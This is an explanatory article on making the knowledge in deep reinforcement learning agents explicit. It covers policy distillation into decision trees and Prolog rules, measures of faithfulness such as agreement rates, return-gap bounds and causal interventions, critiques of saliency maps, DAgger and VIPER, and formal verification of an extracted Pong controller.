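# Making the knowledge in deep reinforcement learning agents explicit: symbolic extraction and metacognitive regulation

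## What a trained policy knows and what it means to make that explicit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the millions, so that its choices collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Atari games and Go, and to control robots. What such a program has learned is stored in its weights, which nobody can read like a rule book. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) lists this opacity among the method's main shortcomings, since people can rarely extract a chain of reasons for the network's choices that they can follow.

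Two related lines of research start from the same few definitions. One tries to write out the network's knowledge in a form that a person or another program can use. The other builds agents that use explicit knowledge, or a running measure of their own reliability, to correct their actions and guide what they learn next.

### States, actions and returns

At each step $t$, an agent in state $s_t$ of its environment takes an action $a_t$, receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, $\pi$. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action. Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. An agent that sees only part of the state, such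 as the stretch of maze in front of it, also needs a memory.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has an incentive to reach it sooner.

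Three more quantities follow from the return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$, which need not come from $\pi$, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is to take $a$ in that state than to follow $\pi$ from the start.

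A table can hold all these numbers for a small problem. If the states are screen images, no table is large enough, and a network has to approximate the numbers. In some designs, the network estimates $Q$ and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In others, the system learns a policy and a value function together, as Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

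### A key, a door and a goal

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a task small enough to work through by hand. A wall with one locked door divides a four-row grid into left and right rooms. The agent and a key start on the left, and the goal is on the right. The agent can move in four directions, pick up the key, or open the door. Each step gives a reward of −0.01, reaching the goal gives 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Because the layout varies between episodes, there are 16,944 reachable states.

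Suppose the agent stands in front of the locked door without the key, which is two cells to its left. The goal is four moves away once the door is open. The quickest route takes ten steps: two moves, a pick-up, two moves back, opening the door, and four moves. With $n$ steps left on the quickest route, the best possible return is $\gamma^{n-1} - (1-\gamma^n)$, where the bracketed term is the discounted step penalty. For $n = 10$ that is 0.818. Wasting an action, such as by pushing against the locked door, lengthens the route to eleven steps, and moving away from the key lengthens it to twelve. The table gives the value of each action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, and compares it with the value for an agent on the same cell that already has the key.

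| Action | $Q$ without the key | Advantage | $Q$ with the key | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0.818 | 0 | 0.874 | −0.038 |
| Move right, into the locked door | 0.800 | −0.018 | 0.892 | −0.019 |
| Move up or down | 0.782 | −0.036 | 0.874 | −0.038 |
| Pick up | 0.800 | −0.018 | 0.892 | −0.019 |
| Open the door | 0.800 | −0.018 | 0.912 | 0 |

The agent is in the same position in both cases, and the only difference is whether it has the key. The best action is to move left without the key and to open the door with it.

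A well-trained network reproduces that switch, but in its own format. Garrido-Merchán's network takes in the state as a string of zeros and ones and puts out a probability for each of the six actions. Most of the probability should fall on "left" in one case and on "open" in the other. Another layout gives another six numbers. One could print the outputs for all 16,944 states and still have no statement about keys, although the outputs do follow a pattern. The paper writes a large part of it as one clause in the logic programming language Prolog:

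$$\text{act}(s, \text{move}(D)) \leftarrow \text{dir\_to}(s, \text{key}, D)$$

Under this clause, the agent in state $s$ moves in direction $D$ if $D$ is the way to the key. With the condition under which it applies, the clause becomes "without the key, go to the key". The expression $\text{dir\_to}$ is a predicate, a named statement that is true or false of a state. The clause is useful because it holds for every layout. People can also write such rules by hand. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several in plain English for MiniGrid, a family of small grid tasks. Under one of them, the agent picks up a key whenever the state contains one, or moves towards it if it is out of reach.

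### Replacing the network or describing it

Someone might extract that clause from a trained network for either of two purposes. It can become part of a readable policy that replaces the network, or it can describe the network, which stays in use while people try to find out what it does and why. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) presents these as the two ways to make reinforcement learning agents more interpretable. They are easy to confuse because the work often begins the same way for both. A researcher records what the trained network, the teacher, does in many states and fits a readable model, the student, to imitate it. This procedure, called distillation, does not determine whether the student will replace the teacher or describe it.

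A replacement is judged by whether it collects a high return, regardless of how the teacher did so, while a description is judged by whether it matches the network, including its mistakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacement in this sense. She says people should use models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Her advice assumes that a readable model can do the task well enough.

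Garrido-Merchán's experiment shows that a program can outperform its teacher without describing it faithfully. In one condition he stopped the teacher's training early, so its preferred actions were often poor. He distilled a Prolog program from those actions, then edited it, keeping only edits that raised the exact return. The edited program beat the teacher in all fifteen training runs and reached the best possible return in fourteen (the abstract claims all fifteen). Yet it chose the same action as the teacher in only about 0.71 of visited states. He calls the result "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". An auditor who took it for an account of the teacher would miss the teacher's errors, which the audit was probably meant to find. When he let the teacher train to convergence, the distilled program scored higher than the teacher even without editing, because a short rule list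 leaves out the network's mistakes in unusual states.

Even perfect agreement would not solve the problem, because different inner workings can produce the same behaviour. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) demonstrates this with policies that behave identically. A formal check confirmed that they produced exactly the same probabilities of moving from state to state in the given environment. Saliency methods, which score how much each input feature influences a decision, nevertheless gave different results for different policies. Saliency scores are unreliable evidence about what happens inside a network, but the policies also behaved differently from one another once the environment changed.

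The key-and-door task makes it easy to see how that could happen. One network might respond to whether the agent is holding a key, another to whether a key is lying on the grid. With a single key these come to the same thing, since the key leaves the floor when the agent picks it up. Put a second key in the room and the networks part ways: one agent heads for the door, the other goes after the spare key. "Without the key, go to the key" fits both networks perfectly until then and correctly describes only one. (The MiniGrid rule above is of the other sort. Taken alone, it would send the agent after the spare key.)

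The vocabulary of a description can also come from its designer rather than from the network. In Garrido-Merchán's program, $\text{dir\_to}$ is a hand-built route search that accounts for walls and the locked door. Nothing suggests that his small network performs a search. The fit between clause and network shows that the network's choices are mostly consistent with taking the shortest route to the key, but it doesn't show that the network computes that route. Garnelo and colleagues raise a related worry about classical symbolic AI, whose hand-made symbols get their meaning from the designer. Testing whether something named in a description drives the decision requires changing it and observing the effect on the choice. This causal faithfulness needs its own measures.

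### The forms that explicit knowledge takes

The same knowledge about keys and doors can be written in several forms. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the agent holds the key or whether the key is to the left, and ends in an action. A rule pairs one condition with one action, and an ordered list of rules makes a policy. A program adds variables and procedures, such as the route search. A finite-state machine has a few modes, here "fetch the key", "go to the door" and "go to the goal", and events that switch between them. It suits agents that must remember what they can no longer see.

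Any of these can run in the network's place. Concepts and sentences usually cannot, so they mostly serve as descriptions. A concept is a pattern in the network's activations that corresponds to something a person would name, such as "has the key". Researchers look for it with a probe, a small model trained to read the concept off the activations. A sentence, such as "the agent moves left to fetch the key", may be based on an approximation of the network rather than on the network itself. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first distils the agent into a decision tree, then extracts from the tree a representation of the agent's behaviour and bases the explanation on that. Errors in the tree are therefore likely to carry over into the explanation.

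All this assumes post-hoc extraction, which starts from a trained network and leaves it unchanged. Other methods build symbolic structure into the agent as it learns. Saulières reviews works up to 2024, of which 54 learn an interpretable policy directly and 34 fit a readable substitute to an opaque one. Trees are the most common substitute, with 17 works. The largest group of directly learned policies is hierarchical, with one policy choosing subtasks and others carrying them out. Saulières notes that researchers developed this approach for performance rather than explanation.

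Garnelo and colleagues give an early example of built-in structure. Their agent moves around a screen, gaining a point when it touches a cross and losing one when it touches a circle. A network trained on 5,000 random images picks out the objects and sorts them by shape. The system then tracks each object from frame to frame and records how nearby objects move relative to one another. The agent learns from reward using only these records, not the pixels. The researchers report that the prototype did far better than a conventional deep network on a version of the game with randomly placed objects, though the games were very simple.

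This arrangement helps with faithfulness because the symbols take part in choosing the action, so there is no separate, hidden policy that they could describe wrongly. Only part of the system is readable, though, since the step from pixels to "cross" still runs through a network. The arrangement also doesn't help anyone who already has a trained network and wants to know what knowledge it contains.

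### Implicit knowledge, explicit knowledge and metacognition

Psychologists made a similar distinction long before deep learning. They call knowledge implicit when it shows in what a person can do, and explicit when the person can state it. In Arthur Reber's experiments of the 1960s, people memorised strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar. Afterwards they could distinguish new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones at better than chance, but they could not state the rules. Ron Sun's CLARION architecture applies this distinction in computing by pairing a network with explicit rules.

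Annette Karmiloff-Smith asked how one kind turns into the other. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she proposed that it happens through representational redescription, in which a child re-represents a skill they already have in new formats that other parts of the mind can use and that the child can eventually put into words. In a study she ran with Bärbel Inhelder, children of about four or five balanced blocks on a bar by feel, including blocks with a hidden weight at one end. Children a couple of years older placed every block at its midpoint and failed with the weighted ones, while children older than that succeeded again. The middle group had acquired a theory, roughly "things balance in the middle", that was worse than the skill it came from. An explicit version of a skill is a new object with its own errors, much like a distilled program. Karmiloff-Smith also allowed for knowledge that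 is explicit enough for other mental processes to use but that the child cannot yet report.

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, trace it to developmental psychology and cite John Flavell's 1979 work. Most later work borrows the two-level model from Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's *Metamemory* (1990). When a student learns vocabulary, the object level memorises the words and the meta level holds a rough model of how that is going. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level ("this word hasn't stuck"), and control carries instructions back down ("go over it again", "stop here"). In a reinforcement learning agent, the object level is the policy and the process that trains it, and the meta level is whatever performs metacognitive regulation by monitoring them and changing how the agent acts or learns.

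Extraction matters for self-regulation because a meta level can work only with information in a usable form, and a few million weights are not usable as they stand. A rule is usable, but so is something simpler, such as an estimate of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues describe a system that learns rules characterising when a neural classifier fails and uses them to correct its output. They also describe one that uses an uncertainty estimate to decide whether to accept a network's medical diagnosis or refer the case. Both examples come from classification rather than from agents that act over time, but the contrast also applies to the grid. An agent with access to the rule about the key can detect that it is at the door without the key, and go back. If it has only an uncertainty estimate, it can stop or ask for help, but it has no indication that the missing key is the problem.

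## How the faithfulness of an extraction is measured

A short list of rules distilled from the key-and-door network can match the network in the actions it chooses, the return it gets, and the reasons for its choices. Each kind of match is harder to check than the one before, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

### Same actions, same return

The agreement rate measures whether student and teacher choose the same actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fit trees and regressions to agents that play Atari games, and compute it as the share of states in which the two actions match. A more general version weights each state by how often the teacher visits it:

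$$1-\varepsilon = \sum_s d_T(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_S(s)=\pi_T(s)]$$

The teacher is $\pi_T$, the student is $\pi_S$, and $d_T(s)$ is the share of the teacher's visits that fall on state $s$. The bracketed term is 1 when the teacher's and student's actions match and 0 when they don't. The disagreement rate, $\varepsilon$, is the share of the teacher's visits on which their actions differ.

The return gap is $J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)$, where $J$ is a policy's average return from the start of an episode. It is negative if the student does better than the teacher.

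Both measures depend on how the teacher is assumed to choose its actions. Many networks output a probability for each action, and Garrido-Merchán counts the most probable action as the teacher's choice. This can misrepresent how the network actually plays. When he stopped training early, his edited programs beat the teachers by about 0.10 in return if the teachers sampled their actions from the probabilities, and by 0.57 if they always took the most probable one.

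Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, constructed an example in which agreement and return point in opposite directions. Picture a corridor with positions numbered from −9 to 9, and an agent that starts at 0. A room below position −8 holds a prize of 30, and the right-hand end of the corridor holds one of 29.5. Nothing else brings any reward, the episode ends when the agent collects a prize, and there is no discounting. The agent has 30 steps, which is plenty. (In the paper's notation, $k=9$, $T=30$ and $\alpha=0.5$.)

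The teacher goes left eight times, then down, and earns 30. A student that always goes left, whatever the state, matches the teacher until position −8, then walks past the room into the dead end and earns 0. Another student that always goes right earns 29.5.

| Student | Own decisions that differ from the teacher's | Return | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

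The paper gives the disagreement rates as $1/T$ and $1-1/T$. The table counts out of ten because both students finish in ten steps. Counting over the teacher's route instead doesn't help, because the always-left student matches eight of the nine moves that take the teacher to its prize, while the always-right student matches none.

Some disagreements reduce the reward far more than others. Going right from the start loses nothing for eight steps, because the agent still has time to turn round and reach the room. Only the ninth step, which commits it to the smaller prize, reduces its reward, by 0.5. The always-left student loses 30 through its single disagreement. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed their tree-fitting algorithm, VIPER, to concentrate on states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward.

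Agreement with a trained agent can also be a poor guide to how well the extracted model plays. In one of Qian and Zhao's tests, a logistic regression agreed with a Ms. Pac-Man agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In another, a decision tree agreed with a Road Runner agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the agent. Some of the tree's disagreement may be harmless, since several of Road Runner's 18 actions could well have the same effect at a given moment.

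High agreement can also mislead because it covers only the states on which it was measured. On LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently, Garrido-Merchán fitted rule lists to states that the teacher had visited. Agreement on such states rose as he made the rules finer, yet the lists almost always crashed, with returns between −467 and −240 compared with the teacher's 221. A small error takes the rule list to states the teacher never visits, where it has no training examples and makes larger errors.

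### What a disagreement costs

An exact formula connects disagreement to return. It goes back to the performance-difference lemma of Sham Kakade and John Langford (2002), and one can derive it by handing control from the student to the teacher one move at a time.

Start with the student in control from the first state, $s_0$, where it can expect a return of $V^S(s_0)$. Let the teacher make the first move, $a_0$, and then give control back. The expected return becomes $Q^S(s_0,a_0)$, so it has changed by the advantage $A^S(s_0,a_0)$. If the teacher also makes the second move, the return changes by a further $\gamma A^S(s_1,a_1)$, discounted because the move comes one step later. Every extra move adds a term of this kind. Once the teacher makes all the moves, the return is the teacher's own, so the terms must add up to the return gap:

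$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^S(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The average is over episodes that the teacher plays, and the superscript $S$ means that the advantages come from the student's values. Each advantage is, on average, $r_t+\gamma V^S(s_{t+1})-V^S(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, every value after $V^S(s_0)$ is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the teacher's discounted rewards minus $V^S(s_0)$.

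Wherever the two policies agree, the teacher's action is also the student's, and a deterministic policy gains nothing by taking the action it would have taken anyway. Those terms are zero. Only the set $D$ of states where they disagree contributes, and grouping the terms by state gives

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D} d_T(s)\,A^S(s,\pi_T(s))$$

Here $d_T$ has to discount later visits in the same way that the return discounts later rewards, so $d_T(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s)$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to 1.

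If all one knows is the disagreement rate, one has to assume the worst about each disagreement. With rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, every value lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no advantage can be larger than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Putting that into the formula gives the worst-case bound:

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)\le\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

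With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and a student that disagrees 1% of the time, the bound is $2\times0.01/0.0001=200$. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so the gap can never exceed 200 and the bound is useless. Rewards matter over roughly the next hundred steps at this discount factor, so a 1% disagreement rate means about one disagreement in that span. The bound allows for that one disagreement to turn the best possible outcome into the worst.

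Garrido-Merchán's advantage-gap certificate keeps the actual advantages instead of assuming the worst:

$$|J(\pi_T)-J(\pi_S)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D}d_T(s)\,|A^S(s,\pi_T(s))|\le\frac{A_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest advantage at any state where the two disagree. If it is 0.05, the same 1% disagreement gives a bound of $0.05\times0.01/0.01=0.05$, which is 4,000 times smaller than 200.

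However, a disagreement that looks trivial can break the 0.05 assumption. Suppose a student plays perfectly except in the earlier example's starting state, in front of the locked door without the key, where it pushes against the door. In the first section's table, a push lowers the return by 0.018, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. But this student stays in the same state and keeps pushing forever, which at −0.01 a step gives a return of −1. If the teacher made just the first move to the left, the student would go on to fetch the key and earn 0.818. The advantage of the teacher's action and the return gap are therefore both 1.818.

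The disagreement rate in this example is 1%. The teacher is at the door only on the first step, which carries a weight of $1-\gamma=0.01$. The remaining weight falls on later steps and on the finished episode, where the teacher and student do not disagree. In the states that the student visits, however, they always disagree, because the student never leaves the door.

The formula also holds with the student's state visits and the teacher's values, a version Bastani and colleagues prove for episodes of fixed length. Under the teacher's values, each push lowers the expected return by only 0.0182, but the student repeats it on every step, so the loss over an effective hundred steps is again 1.82. Anyone who reports an agreement rate should therefore say whether it was measured on states the teacher visits or states the student visits.

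Garrido-Merchán calculated both bounds for his key-and-door programs. The figures are averages over the middle half of fifteen training runs, and the teacher always takes its most probable action.

| Teacher | Student | Disagreement rate | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Distilled program | 0.050 | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Stopped early | Distilled program | 0.292 | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
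| Stopped early | Edited program | 0.315 | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

Returns in this task can differ by at most 198, so the worst-case bounds are all vacuous. In the top and bottom rows, the certificate equals the actual difference, which is a gain. With the fully trained teachers, the student's action was at least as good as the teacher's at every disagreement in all fifteen runs. The same was true of the edited programs in fourteen runs. In the middle row, some disagreements helped the student and others hurt it. The certificate adds up their sizes regardless of direction, so it is about twice the actual difference.

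The certificate is less useful as a guarantee than it looks, because calculating it takes a complete model of the environment and the student's value in every state where the two policies disagree. Anyone who has these can calculate both returns directly, as Garrido-Merchán does. The certificate is more useful for showing which disagreements reduce the return, and by how much. In tasks too large to enumerate, researchers would have to estimate all of these quantities from sampled episodes, with the usual margin of error.

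### The same reasons

Neither agreement nor return can show whether the student bases its actions on the same features as the network. Suppose two features of the environment always occur together in the states that the agent visits, and the network responds to one while the student responds to the other. They choose the same action in all of those states, so the disagreement rate is 0 and, by the formula above, so is the return gap. States in which the features differ would distinguish the policies, but $d_T$ gives those states no weight, so collecting more data from ordinary play wouldn't help. The two networks in the first section that could be told apart only with a spare key are an example.

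An explanation must also be causally faithful, meaning that the features it mentions must drive the network's decision. The test is to change one of these features, keep everything else as fixed as possible, and check whether the network's action changes as the explanation predicts. If the rule is "with the key, open the door", taking the key away should stop the network from trying to open the door.

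In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) applied this kind of test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the screen. Researchers then infer from the bright areas what the agent is paying attention to. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some were impossible to test. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

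Saliency methods intervene on the image, but Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring produces screens the game could never display, and the network's output on such screens may not mean much. They instead changed the state of the game and had the game render the screen. For this they used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can move bricks, enemies and other objects. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which alter more than the experimenter intended. Moving the player, for instance, may change its distance from every enemy at once.

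They trained agents on two games and tested three hypotheses that the saliency maps had suggested:

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps lit up around a gap in the wall of bricks, which fits a well-known story that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. It faded when they shifted them left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.
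- In Amidar, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, as if the agent used it as a guide. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then collected less reward, usually because it died early, yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. The size of the change in saliency was only weakly related to the size of the change in reward, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27.
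- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to be more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent watched for nearby danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most weak correlations, some of them in the opposite direction. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, there was no significant effect.

People formed the impression about nearby enemies by watching the saliency maps, and measuring the distances was enough to undermine it. The result for the score is more mixed. Altering the score display harmed the agent's play, so the map had highlighted something the network uses, but it didn't show how. This fits the researchers' conclusion that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but poor for confirming them.

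The Breakout test is weaker evidence about the agent itself. The researchers tracked the saliency map but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels, or at tunnels in one part of the wall. The study also covers only two games and one training method. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), described in the first section, adds more recent evidence against inferring an agent's reasons from saliency maps.

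A student tree could match a network's play without using all the information the network relies on, such as the score in Amidar. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route will see the same scores at the same points along it. A tree that used only the positions of the player and the enemies might therefore match the network throughout such a game, even if the network also relied on the score. Changing the score would reveal the difference, because it would worsen the network's play but not the tree's.

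To separate features that always occur together, an intervention has to create a situation that never arises in ordinary play, such as a room with two keys. The network was not trained on such situations, so although its response shows which feature it follows there, the response may be partly an accident of how it extrapolates. The best interventions therefore produce states that the environment allows and that are as close as possible to familiar ones.

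If nobody knows which feature to change, one can change the whole environment and see whether student and teacher still behave alike. Garrido-Merchán fitted students to a teacher on an 8×8 key-and-door grid, then ran both the students and the teacher on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. Decision trees that used absolute positions, such as the agent's column, earned 0.612 and 0.505 on the original grid, where the teacher earned 0.966. (The paper says in places that the trees matched the teacher there, which these scores contradict.) On the other two grids the trees earned nothing, while the teacher still earned 0.950 and 0.978, so the trees had not captured what the teacher relies on.

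Students that used relations, such as the direction of the key, did as well as the teacher on all three grids. Among these students, agreement with the teacher on the original grid poorly predicted how well they would transfer. The Prolog rule list agreed with the teacher in about 90.7% of states and the relational trees in 98.7%, but they did equally well on the new grids.

A failure on shifted states is more informative than a success. If the student fails where the teacher succeeds, the two can't be using the same rule, but both may succeed using different rules. The Prolog list, with its hand-built route search, may well work differently from its teacher.

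### Whether a person can predict the policy

An extraction can do well on all these tests and still be of no use to a reader. One of Bastani and colleagues' trees plays Atari Pong perfectly but has 769 nodes. A person could trace a single decision through it, but few people could tell from it how the agent will play. Simulatability measures how often a person who is given the explanation and a new situation can predict what the policy will do.

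Qian and Zhao showed several Ms. Pac-Man states and a decision tree to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and asked them which action the tree would choose. They recorded accuracy and response time, and had the participants rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

This tests whether people can predict the student tree, not the network it imitates. If someone predicts the tree correctly 95% of the time, and the tree agrees with the network 80% of the time, the person could be right about the network as little as 75% of the time, because the two kinds of error may fall on different states. To learn whether people understand the network, researchers have to ask them about the network's actions.

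People can also follow an explanation without understanding it. The trees in this study test unnamed features that a network extracted from the screen, so a typical step is to check whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A participant can get every answer right by comparing numbers, without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Trust ratings don't solve this problem, because people can trust a tree that misdescribes the network.

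A more demanding test would take the explanation away before asking people to predict the agent's behaviour, and would include a second group who had only watched the agent play. People can easily predict some behaviour with no explanation, and without the second group, researchers would wrongly attribute those correct predictions to the explanation.

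## Copying a policy into a decision tree

Each node of a decision tree compares one quantity with a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. The path starts at the top and ends at a leaf, which gives the action. Researchers usually fit trees with CART, an algorithm from 1984. It takes a list of states, each labelled with the teacher's action, finds the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each of the two groups.

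Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of the group's states with action $k$. A list of ten states from the key-and-door task, six labelled "move left" and four labelled "open the door", has impurity $1-0.36-0.16=0.48$. If the agent has the key in exactly the four "open the door" states, the test "has the key" splits the list into two groups with impurity 0, and CART stops. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which states to put on the list.

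### Why plain imitation fails

The obvious way to build the list is to let the teacher play and record the states it visits and the actions it takes. This is called imitation, or behaviour cloning. In cart-pole, a standard task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. A good teacher keeps the pole close to vertical, so the list contains hardly any states with a steeply leaning pole. A student fitted to the list pushes a moment too late, and the pole leans further than it ever did for the teacher. The student's action there is a guess based on other states, and a bad guess makes the pole lean further still. The rule lists in the previous section that crashed in LunarLander failed in this way.

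These errors add up quickly. Suppose each step earns one point, the student has a 1% chance of an error at every step, and it never recovers after its first error. On average, it loses about 37 of the 100 points available in a 100-step episode, and about 114 of 200 in a 200-step episode. If it recovered after every error and lost only one point each time, it would lose an average of 1 point in the shorter episode and 2 in the longer one. Without recovery, while the error rate $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss grows with the square of the episode's length $T$, as roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$.

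Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell devised DAgger (dataset aggregation) to deal with this. The teacher plays only the first round. In later rounds the latest student plays, and the algorithm records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains the next student on all of them. Once a student has let the pole lean, the examples show how the teacher would right it.

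DAgger needs a teacher that can provide an action for any state, which a network can, and an environment where the student's mistakes do no harm, usually a simulator. It also assumes that the teacher's actions are good in states that a competent policy rarely reaches. A network trained on few such states may produce poor actions in them.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared DAgger with plain imitation by fitting roughly 40,000 students, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, to already trained teachers. DAgger produced better students both on classic control tasks such as cart-pole and on the simulated robots of MuJoCo.

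### How VIPER builds a tree

DAgger in its basic form treats every disagreement with the teacher alike. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, weights each state by what is at stake in it. It works in rounds:

1. Let the teacher play several episodes in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label each state visited with the action that the teacher would take.
3. Add these labelled states to the list from earlier rounds.
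4. Draw a new list from the full one, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a tree to the new list with CART.

After the last round, VIPER compares all the trees and keeps the best. The weight is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the teacher's values. It equals the return lost if the agent takes the worst possible action once and the teacher plays from then on. With the pole upright, a wrong push costs almost nothing because the teacher can correct it. With the pole about to fall and 150 steps to go, a wrong push costs up to 150. VIPER's list therefore contains many copies of the second state and few of the first, and CART, which needs no modification, works hardest on the states that appear most often.

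In the key-and-door task, the weighting would change much less. In front of the locked door, the weight is 0.036 without the key and 0.038 with it, because a single mistake there wastes at most two steps.

On Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21, Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score with each method:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
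| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting also improves the provable bound on the return gap, at least for some kinds of student. With unweighted DAgger, the gap is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the training error and $u$ is the largest loss of return that a single wrong action can cause in any state. If one mistake can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, $u$ is about as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. With the weights, the bound becomes $T\varepsilon_w$, where $\varepsilon_w$ is the weighted training error, so a high-stakes state raises the bound only if the student chooses the wrong action there.

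This guarantee doesn't cover decision trees, because its proof requires a training loss that is convex in the student's parameters. This means that the loss at a setting halfway between two others is never higher than the average of their losses. For students that meet this requirement, some algorithms guarantee results over many rounds nearly as good as those of the best fixed student. A tree's error isn't convex, because moving a threshold has no effect until it passes a recorded state, and then the error jumps. VIPER refits the tree to the accumulated data in each round, which works well in practice but carries no guarantee, so the only way to find out a VIPER tree's return is to run it.

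The weight is also crude, because it depends on the worst available action, not the one the student would take. In the corridor example from the previous section, an impossible move, such as going down where there is no room, ends the episode with no reward. The worst action therefore loses 30 at every position from −8 to 8. All the weights are equal, so resampling does not favour the student that always goes right over the one that always goes left.

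Some teachers have no $Q$ because their training produced only action probabilities. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace $Q$ with the logarithm of the action probability. This is justified in one formulation of reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. For a network trained in another way, the weight may reflect the network's confidence more than how much reward depends on the choice.

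### What the proofs cover

A tree divides the possible states into regions with straight edges and assigns one action to each. If the environment's physics is also simple, the tree and the environment together can be written as a large set of linear inequalities, which a standard solver can search for a failure. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which the paddle runs along the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. Their network reached the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from it that also played perfectly.

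They then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, since the same argument then applies from the new position. For their screen size and ball speed, the limit is 40 steps. The solver, Z3, found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

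The researchers found two ways to fix this. They could add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the troublesome region, or leave the tree unchanged and make the paddle one unit longer. After either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

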